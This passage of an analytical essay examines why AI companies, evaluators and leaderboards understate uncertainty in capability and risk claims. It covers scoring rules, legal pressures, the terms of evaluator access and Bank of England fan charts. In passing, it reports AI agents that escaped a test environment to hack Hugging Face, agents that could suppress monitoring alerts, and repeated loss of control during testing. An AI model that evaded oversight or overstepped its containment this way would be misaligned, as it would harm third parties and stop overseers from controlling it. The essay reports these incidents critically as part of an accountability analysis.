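Whoever pays for forecasts can remove much of the temptation by charging for both width and misses. Charging only for misses would not work. Yaniv and Foster describe students who realised that they could hit a 95% target by answering "zero to one billion" to 95% of the questions. The interval score avoids this. For a 90% interval from l to u, the forecaster's penalty is

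(u − l) + 20 × (the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

The 20 is 2 divided by 0.10, the share of outcomes that a 90% interval is supposed to miss. For a 95% interval, it would be 2/0.05, or 40.

This rewards honesty because forecasters expect the best score when they give a range they believe has a 90% chance of containing the outcome, with a 5% chance on each side. Raising the upper end by one point always loses 1 point, but it saves 20 points if the outcome lies above the new end. Raising it further is worthwhile only while the chance of that is more than 1 in 20. The same reasoning applies to the lower end.

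The table applies the rule to the normal belief with a standard deviation of 10.

| Range around the best estimate | Chance that it contains the outcome | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ±5.4, the best range under Yaniv and Foster's formula | 41% | 85 |
| ±8.2, half the honest width | 59% | 63 |
| ±16.4, the honest 90% interval | 90% | 41 |
| ±32.9, twice the honest width | 99.9% | 66 |

The range that would most please Yaniv and Foster's audience incurs twice the penalty of the honest one here. The forecaster knows the same things in every row, so a range that is too tight may reflect the forecaster's incentives more than their beliefs.

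The rule, however, rewards honesty only on average. In any single case, a forecaster who gives a range half as wide as the honest one has a 63% chance of a lower penalty than the honest forecaster, because most outcomes fall near the middle. Over many forecasts, the honest forecaster does better because the narrow range occasionally misses by a lot. A company that releases a few major models a year would take a long time to build a meaningful record. The rule also works only if forecasters lose money or reputation when they are penalized.

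Scoring a forecast requires, above all, that someone later observe the outcome on the same scale. Central banks' inflation forecasts can be scored because statistical agencies eventually publish the inflation rate. An AI company could forecast its next model's score on a fixed test, or the result an outside evaluator will get. Scoring those forecasts would reward honesty about the measurement, but it wouldn't show whether the test measures the right thing.

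The rule can't score a verbal risk rating, and adding a number to the rating would help only a little. If one company puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% a year and another puts it at 1%, a year without a catastrophe is only about 1% more likely under the first estimate than under the second. Even decades without a catastrophe would provide little evidence about which company was right.

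## Pressures on AI companies

An AI company pays for its safeguards, but other people would suffer most of the harm if a dangerous model lacked them. In the earlier threshold example, a miss was nine times as bad as a false alarm, so safeguards were worth adding once the chance that the model had crossed the threshold exceeded 10%. If the company bears only a tenth of the harm from a miss, its own cutoff is 1/(1 + 0.9), or 53%. If competition also makes delay twice as bad for the company, the cutoff rises to 2/(2 + 0.9), or 69%. A company that has promised to act at 10% but would rather wait until 53% has a reason to report a chance below 10%, and it can often do so by leaving out part of the uncertainty.

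So far this is only a motive. The evidence that it changes what companies publish is uneven.

### Release dates and rivals

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models in one week of September 2026, as Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* Free Systems' online index, *Model Cards*, lists eight OpenAI models between August 2025 and September 2026, about one every two months, and seven Anthropic models between April and September 2026.

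In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for safety tests that had once taken months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Frequent releases are less direct evidence that testers were rushed, since a company can hire more testers and automate their work.

If testers are short of time and skip the slow work of finding the best prompts and tools, a model's score will probably be too low. An ordinary error bar doesn't account for this, so it will be just as narrow.

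The best testimony about rivalry comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing certain thresholds would have required a slowdown while competitors kept building. He does not believe that Anthropic actually made unreasonable calls under this pressure. He had a reason to emphasise the pressure, since he was explaining why Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but few insiders have described so plainly how a safety rule can distort a capability claim.

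OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

Clauses that let a company openly relax a requirement weaken the safeguards but might make its capability claims more honest, because the company has less need to insist that its model is below the threshold.

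### Customers and investors

Customers see a model's launch announcement before its system card, which they may never open. In September, Anthropic called its new models the "most advanced models for coding and knowledge work", and OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model". Campsie and colleagues found that labs often report different tests, or run the same test with different tools and settings. If a company reported an uncertainty interval wide enough to include its rival's score, it would weaken its own headline claim.

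Investors have a large financial stake in the release schedule. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) estimates from the filing that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand and had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. Anthropic will need enormous revenue or more investment to pay for that, so a long delay to a major model would be costly.

Yet Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is hardly reassuring. Anthropic submitted it on 26 October to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which requires the filing before a company sells shares to the public. The document devotes 90 pages to risk, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

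Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks Anthropic played down the danger quite a lot and tried to sound like a normal company, mentioning existential risk only briefly. Both descriptions can be right, because a company can warn of a terrible outcome without saying how likely it is. The warning is also compatible with the "low" rating Anthropic gave in August, if Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is unlikely but would be immense.

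This evidence shows that Anthropic has strong commercial reasons to keep releasing models, but not that an investor or customer ever caused anyone to understate uncertainty.

### Companies as their own judges

A company that sets the threshold, runs the test and grades the result can resolve doubt at any of these steps. Gallagher, who writes for the nonprofit watchdog the Midas Project, describes a case at each step.

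xAI resolved the doubt by deciding where its threshold applied. In August 2025 it adopted a rule against deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. It subsequently released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Even if that score came from 1,000 independent questions, the 95% interval would run from about 46% to 52%, so xAI could not be sure that the model was below the limit.

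Google's case was about whether it had to run new tests at all. In February 2026 it released an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, more than double Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that the earlier model's evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done additional evaluations and that these "confirm that the model was safe to launch", a very confident claim given how much the score had risen.

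GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI disagreed but conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported in February. OpenAI said the safeguards were needed only if the model was also capable of long-range autonomy, which it acknowledged it had no robust way to measure. It therefore treated a capability it couldn't measure well as absent. In biology, it had done the opposite with ChatGPT agent, adding safeguards without definitive evidence.

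The Midas Project looks for violations, so its cases don't show how often companies judge themselves leniently. OpenAI does not always resolve doubt in its own favour. According to an August article in Fortune (2026), it decided that the model Astra had reached the company's highest cybersecurity threshold, paused some internal work on the model, and said that the stronger security had required "substantial engineering work".

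### Laws against misleading statements

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the law most directly aimed at companies' claims about catastrophic risk. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), bars frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

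A true statement can still be misleading, so the rule might cover one that leaves out a very wide uncertainty range. But the law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances", so good faith alone is not a defence. A company could still argue that reporting a score without a range is reasonable because it is normal in the field, and Bean and colleagues' survey of benchmark papers would support that argument.

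The law also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, which they can do in a system card. However, the law lets them define their own thresholds and doesn't require them to report ranges. It doesn't require independent checks of the claims either, because legislators removed a provision that would have required audits starting in 2030, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill.

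The fine is small. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year in early 2026, and at that rate the company would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes. Bad publicity and a court order to hand over internal documents would probably worry it more.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue deceptive claims under older consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported an ongoing investigation on 30 September, a day after several of the companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, citing an unnamed person familiar with the inquiry, reports that the FTC asked about security incidents and safeguards and requested marketing materials.

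*AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the FTC asks whether a claim or omission that matters to consumers is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. This standard suits capability claims better than SB 53 does, since a company that advertises a lead over a rival might have to show that the lead was more than noise. It suits risk ratings less well, because the FTC would have to show that a rating such as "very low" mattered to consumers. The FTC has not announced any finding.

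### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July attack in which hundreds of the company's agents left their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

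Bonta accuses OpenAI of being misleading about its safeguards more than its test scores. The accusation concerns OpenAI's public assurances that it monitored its models and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

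OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a company spokesperson said that the suit singles OpenAI out over a problem every major lab has found, and pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports the company has published since.

If the allegations are true, OpenAI understated a systematic error. A promise that a test environment is secure depends on an estimate of how often the environment will fail, and OpenAI appears not to have published one.

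### Honest ranges, vague wording or silence

The suit also shows why a company might regret being candid. Bonta used OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including an October report that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts and a later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. He also cited nearly a decade of OpenAI's warnings about AI cyberattacks, which help show that the company knew of the danger.

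Four nonprofits did the same to five AI companies that month. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also quotes Anthropic's amended share filing, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If a company published a risk of "between one in 10,000 and one in 100", plaintiffs would probably quote the higher figure.

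Vague wording is legally safer because, if a company writes "low" and an employee has privately estimated 2%, a court would first have to decide what "low" means. Gallagher describes a similar choice by Anthropic, which published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 just before the law took effect. That framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

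OpenAI may have chosen not to report the loss-of-control risk of its latest models. In May 2026 it published the framework that SB 53 requires, and committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the system cards for GPT-5.6 or Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law, and it did rate both models under its older Preparedness Framework, but that framework has no category for loss of control. The missing tiers might be an administrative lapse, but they left loss of control, the danger behind the summer's incidents, without a rating.

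The share filing is the best example of liability producing a more open statement. Under US securities law, a company can be liable for leaving an important risk out of such a filing, and Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for automated research that it had publicly said in August it had not reached. Two more months of progress could also explain the change. But liability for omissions could plausibly have this effect, because a company can't protect itself by saying less, as it can when it is liable only for what it says. Neither kind of liability has yet led a company to give a probability or a range for catastrophic risk. That would probably take a law that requires an estimate and protects companies that give an honest one.

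### Reasons to sound uncertain or alarmed

AI companies also face pressure to sound uncertain. Lawyers add warnings because listing another risk takes little effort, while omitting one can be expensive. Writing "We cannot rule it out" also protects whoever signs the document, because the company can say that it warned everyone if the model turns out to be dangerous, or that it was being careful if the model turns out to be harmless.

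Uncertainty can also delay regulation. In 1969 a tobacco executive wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product", meaning that the industry could fight the evidence on smoking by keeping the question open. AI companies can similarly argue that the science is too young for binding standards. They may be right. Gallagher cites Dean Ball's argument that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and thinks Ball is probably right that policymakers shouldn't write technical standards. But the argument becomes suspicious when a company making it also says the science is mature enough to show that its models are safe.

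Critics also say that frightening claims are advertising, because a model that could break into any computer sounds like a powerful product. Anthropic's claims about automated research could work this way. Its risk reports describe AI that speeds up AI research as a potential catastrophe. According to Mowshowitz, its share filing presents the same technology as the core of the business plan, without which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals. Overstating the speed-up would therefore please investors, even though it would worry regulators.

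The advertising theory explains some alarming claims better than others. It predicts that companies will exaggerate what their models can do while sounding confident that they can control them. It doesn't explain why OpenAI disclosed that its agents could disable monitoring, or why Anthropic disclosed that its biology filters had been off for some conversations for eleven months. Bonta suggests a subtler motive, calling OpenAI's statements about the Hugging Face attack "self-serving". Bonta complains that talk of "rogue" AI obscures the company's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. On that reading, the statements would alarm readers about the technology while reassuring them about the people in charge of it.

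### Habit, cost and lack of training

Habit explains much of why AI companies leave out error bars, since most academic benchmark papers omit them too and many company researchers come from the same field. Lack of space is not the reason, since Campsie and colleagues collected about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards. But habit doesn't easily explain why a single document, such as the Astra card, gives intervals for some tests and not others, unless different teams wrote the different parts.

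The cost of repeated runs excuses some omissions. Each run in Anthropic's protein-design comparison had a $10,000 budget, so thirty runs instead of three would have required $300,000 and a lot of expert time to check the results. That is a serious obstacle for a university, but much less so for a company with $131 billion. Cost doesn't excuse a missing error bar on an ordinary set of questions, because the standard formula needs only the score and the number of questions.

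Some authors may not know which formula to use, and statisticians themselves disagree about small tests and grouped questions. But lack of training should make some intervals too wide as well as too narrow.

These explanations predict different patterns of missing error bars.

| Explanation | Where error bars should be missing |
|---|---|
| Incentives | Mostly where the range would weaken the company's claim |
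| Habit | On the same kinds of test every time, whatever the score |
| Cost | On slow and expensive tests, but not on cheap question sets |
| Lack of training | In chapters by particular teams, whatever the score |

A researcher could test this by collecting every comparison between a score and a threshold, a rival or a human baseline, calculating any missing error bars, and checking whether each error bar included the figure that the company wanted to stay below or beat. If companies omitted 70% of the error bars that included that figure and 50% of those that didn't, about 90 comparisons of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. The researcher would need more if comparisons within the same card tended to share one style.

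The fairest comparison would follow one test through several of a company's system cards, because the number of questions, the cost and often the team stay the same while the score changes. Habit, cost and lack of training would be poor explanations for an error bar that disappears as the score approaches the threshold. In their surveys, Bean, Reed, Reuel and their colleagues counted missing information but did not examine whether it would have weakened the claim.

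The direction of mistakes is a second clue to whether they come from bias or carelessness. In four places, Anthropic's public wording on automated research was more reassuring than the material behind it. But its summary for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was mistakenly more alarming, with "low" instead of "very low". If mistakes were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur three times in eight, so these five mistakes can't distinguish bias from carelessness.

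If Karnofsky is right that Anthropic's commitment to pause discouraged it from expressing doubt, the company should have become more willing to do so after it dropped the commitment in February 2026. It did so in August, when it raised two risk ratings and said that it had become less confident. But its models had also improved, and it had discovered serious failures in its own monitoring. Either could have caused the same change.

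## Pressures on outside evaluators and researchers

Outside evaluators and academic researchers usually have no model to sell, but they have their own reasons to understate uncertainty. Evaluators need a company's consent to test its unreleased models, and researchers need editors and readers, who tend to prefer firm results. Evaluators may also have a reason to exaggerate danger, since alarm increases demand for their work.

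### What evaluators need from companies

METR has described its position more openly than most evaluators. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and they have given it model access and tokens, the units of model use they normally charge for. These companies also supply information. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers read five passages Anthropic had removed from its public February report and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

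METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how this dependence can limit what the public learns. METR was studying whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies could not veto the final report, but any of them could have withdrawn partway through, for any reason, without METR telling the public. They could also remove non-public details, and METR disclosed a removal only if it judged the details highly relevant to its conclusions.

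METR wrote that its need for good relationships with companies affected these terms and some of its later decisions. It rarely fought redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". Leaving out weak claims is normal editing, but if an evaluator is stricter with those that embarrass a company than with those that flatter it, the report will make the evidence look more favourable and more settled than it is.

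Because a company could leave the pilot without public notice, readers also can't treat silence as bad news. If a fifth company had joined and left, readers would not have known that anything was missing.

Until recently, outside evaluators often got only the finished model, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that this is too late to catch dangers that arise while a company is using the model internally. Tests of the model alone also can't show whether the company's monitoring works.

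A short testing window limits even ordinary capability tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that one of METR's standard evaluations takes one to two weeks or more. The testers first try out tools and settings on a small set of practice tasks. They then launch about 1,000 runs, restart the ones that break, and have several people check suspicious runs for cheating. An evaluator with only a few days would have to skip some of this. Less practice would tend to make the score too low, and less checking would tend to make it too high, but the error bar would look much the same in both cases.

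### What the agreements say

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under METR's older terms with Anthropic. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, which METR published on 20 October, or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions. After showing Anthropic the text, the reviewers made minor changes to the wording and method but changed none of their conclusions. They called the review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so they could judge whether Anthropic's argument followed from its evidence but had little means of checking the evidence itself.

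Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced better terms for future work. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises METR "employee-like access" and says METR will publish its results. Six METR employees now have desks and equipment at the company, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but it can't veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

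In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. This access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

| Evaluator | Access | What the company controls | What the evaluator can tell readers |
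|---|---|---|---|
| METR, misalignment review of Anthropic | Internal risk report only | Publication and every part of the text | That Anthropic had a veto and made no redactions |
| METR, team inside Anthropic | Employee-like, for six people | Non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether the findings depend on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Confidential information and the use of employees' statements | How these limits affect its conclusions |
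| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Which access requests OpenAI declined, and how redactions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo's agreement bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

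That rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could also keep uncertainty out of the published account. Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that a monitor probably misses a third of the cases it should catch. Nobody has measured the miss rate, so OpenAI might reasonably refuse to confirm it and Apollo might be unable to prove it. Apollo could then say that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but it could not report the engineer's doubt about the monitor.

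Assessors may not hear many such doubts. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

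The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction on Transluce. Transluce will study at least one such model, and a company's newest internal model is often its most capable. However, Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people with authority over OpenAI will see the unpublished results.

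Of the other two assessors, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model gets rewards for good results) and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

The evaluators are also funded differently. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Anthropic has a much larger arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and concedes that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Audits in other industries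 suggest that inspectors are more lenient when the inspected company chooses and pays them.

### How independent METR has been

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

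These are good reasons to worry about capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the organisation it oversees. The best evidence against capture is METR's published work. In May, METR wrote that Anthropic's published evidence did not justify the rating for automated research, and Anthropic did not use its veto. In November, METR contradicted Anthropic on whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. METR also volunteered the list of compromises in its spring pilot, which few readers would have discovered otherwise.

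The unredacted October review is weaker evidence. Reviewers who know that a company can veto their work may soften it before the company sees it, and a record of redactions wouldn't show that. METR's sharpest disagreement came after the veto ended, which would fit with the veto having restrained it, but by then METR also had much more information and Anthropic's models had improved. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in both May and November. Readers can't tell from this whether METR was reluctant to contradict the main conclusion or thought it was right.

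### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measurement is the 50% time horizon, which it struggled to estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the range around it has become very wide. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its test tasks and records how long they take. It then gives a model the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b × log₂(h/t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, and b sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon.

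In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart, with an estimate of at least 16 hours and a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. AI models had been doubling their time horizon roughly every seven months, according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a Sky News story. At that rate, the interval covers about 19 months of progress. METR warns on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

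The range is wide because METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less. A METR staff member writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that only 19 software tasks in the suite would take people more than eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

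A simplified example shows how this widens the interval. Suppose a model solves 70% of a group of tasks that take about eight hours, and b is 0.6. The formula then gives a time horizon of 21 hours, well beyond the length of the tasks that produced the estimate. With 19 independent tasks, the standard error of the 70% is about 10 points. If the true rate is 60%, the time horizon is only 13 hours, and if it is 80%, 40 hours. These two time horizons differ by a factor of three, even if b is known exactly.

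Running the same 19 tasks more often would help only a little. METR needs longer tasks, but to time one that takes 50 hours, it has to pay a skilled person for more than a week of work, possibly several times over.

The interval leaves out other errors. METR thinks it probably overestimates how long its tasks would take an expert, because the people it hires have less context than someone who does such work every day. In March 2026 it also corrected a mistake in its statistical method that had affected its published figures.

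Changing the tasks gives a rough check on the intervals. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task suite and remeasured 14 models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals. This is reassuring, though the two suites share many tasks and the old intervals were wide.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found a pattern that this check could miss. In seven models measured on both suites, Costa estimated that differences between models were about 1.2 times as large on the new suite, on a logarithmic scale. A model with four times another's time horizon on the old suite would have about 5.3 times the other's on the new one. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39, but it suggests that part of an apparent acceleration could come from switching suites. Someone who joined old and new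 measurements into one trend would not see this effect in the error bars for individual models.

Discussing the extremely wide interval for Opus 4.6, Joel Becker of METR told Sky News in February, "We're increasingly nervous about the measurements that we're putting out there." He added that the uncertainty was real and that METR did not want to hide behind it.

The Sky News story conveyed much of this doubt in words. It explained that small changes to the tests might have changed the result, and that progress could be slowing down as easily as speeding up. But it left out both the estimate and METR's interval of 6 to 98 hours. OpenAI's summary of METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol also left out the numbers, and in both cases the writer understood that the measurement was uncertain. Two cases can't show how common this is among journalists or companies.

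### Journals and forecasts

Researchers who have no agreement with any AI company still compete for publication, and a clear improvement is easier to publish than an uncertain one. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) measured this preference by following 221 survey experiments that a programme had approved before anyone knew the results. Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than studies with null results. Most of the gap arose because researchers never wrote up the null results, perhaps because they expected editors to reject them.

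These were social science experiments, and AI conferences may filter results differently. But if they do favour clear wins, published error bars will be misleading even when researchers compute them correctly, because readers won't see the results that were filtered out. Suppose a new training method raises a score by 1 point, and each team that tests it has a standard error of 2 points. If conferences accept only statistically significant gains, a team has to observe a gain of at least 3.9 points, which about 7% of teams will do by luck. Those teams will report an average gain of 4.8 points, and their 95% intervals will contain the true gain only 65% of the time.

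Competition for attention can also reward forecasters for sounding confident. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a long study of predictions by 284 political and economic experts, found that those in demand with the media were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues. Fame may have made them overconfident, or journalists may have preferred people who already sounded sure.

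The Sky News story includes examples of the kind of statement about AI that spreads. One METR researcher had posted that the future was "going to be totally insane and chaotic", and another writer had asked in a widely shared newsletter when they must start "kicking and screaming". The same story reported Becker's doubts, so careful statements can also get coverage. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, puts a forecasting failure in its title, which suggests that some audiences reward people for admitting mistakes.

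Forecasts of AI progress can also seem to confirm each other when they rely on the same data. Costa collected 71 measurements and other quantitative findings that forecasters might use, and found that 52 came from METR's time horizon programme. If METR's tasks favour a certain kind of model, every forecast built on them will share the error, and five forecasts that agree may give readers little more information than one.

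### Leaderboards

On Chatbot Arena, people read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score and rank the models, much as chess federations use game results to rate players. A high rank is valuable advertising for a model's developer.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model and then publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they also had an interest in the result.

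The team also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. If 17 points is a typical gap between identical models, the standard error of one score is about 15. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would then look about 30 points better than it is. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single pair.

Access to data was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the leaderboard's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. To test whether this data helps, they trained versions of one model with different amounts of it. The model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% with no leaderboard data to 49.9% with the most.

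The leaderboard's operators disputed much of this. They said that any provider could submit models for private testing, and that a company that submits fewer is not treated unfairly. They also said that they publish the score of the model a company releases, not its highest score from testing. This answers part of the objection, because the 30 points gained by luck disappear if the published score comes only from votes cast after the company chose its model. The operators pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions graded by an AI, so a gain there need not mean an equal gain among human voters. They also objected to a simulation in which testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Because the simulated versions differed in quality, some of that gain came from picking a better model, which is a legitimate reason to test several.

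When Meta launched Llama 4, it advertised the second-place score of an experimental version tuned for conversation. The leaderboard's operators later tested the version that the public could download, and it ranked 32nd. An error bar on the first score would not have warned readers, because the score belonged to a different model from the one they could download. The operators said that Meta should have made this clearer, and they changed their policies.

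The leaderboard began as a university research project. Its operators later turned it into a company, which raised $100 million from investors in 2025 and began selling evaluations that September. The AI developers whose models it ranks can now also be its customers.

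## Central bank fan charts as a remedy

In February 1996 the Bank of England began publishing its inflation forecast as a fan chart, which shows widening bands, each with a stated probability. An AI company that did the same for its test scores would commit itself to a range, and outsiders could later check whether that range had been too narrow. The Bank's thirty years of experience are a good guide to what this would achieve and to how a forecaster that publishes a range every quarter can still go wrong.

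### How the Bank built its fan

From 1993 to 1996 the Bank drew its forecast as a line with a shaded area that extended above and below it by the average past forecast error. Britton, Fisher and Whitley (1998), in *The Inflation Report projections*, explain that inflation should have fallen inside the area just over half the time. But readers often mistook the edges for upper and lower limits and paid too much attention to small changes in the line.

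The fan that replaced it needs three numbers for each future date:

- The mode is the single most likely inflation rate.
- The width starts from the Bank's forecast errors over the previous ten years. The Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), which has set interest rates since 1997, could then widen or narrow it by judgement.
- The skew is the gap between the average of all possible outcomes (the mean) and the mode. It shows whether the risks lie mostly on one side.

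The skew came from specific risks. In 1997 several building societies turned into banks and their members received windfalls. The Bank's central view was that people would spend only a small part of the money in the first year, but it thought spending was much more likely to be above that amount than below it. In such cases, staff ran an economic model with the alternative assumption, and the committee judged how likely that assumption was. To use invented numbers, if the chance was 25% and the extra spending would add 1.6 percentage points to inflation, this risk contributed 0.25 × 1.6, or 0.4 points, to the skew.

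The Bank turned the three numbers into a curve called the two-piece normal, which joins halves of two normal curves at the mode m:

f(x) = A exp(−(x − m)²/(2s₁²)) for x below m

f(x) = A exp(−(x − m)²/(2s₂²)) for x above m

A = √(2/π)/(s₁ + s₂)

Here s₁ is the lower spread, s₂ is the upper spread, and A makes the total probability equal 1. Suppose the mode is 2%, the lower spread is 0.5 and the upper spread is 1.0. Each side's share of the probability is proportional to its spread, so 0.5/1.5, or one third, lies below the mode. The mean is

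m + √(2/π)(s₂ − s₁) = 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 2.4%

The chance of inflation above 3% is 21%, while the chance of inflation below 1% is only 1.5%.

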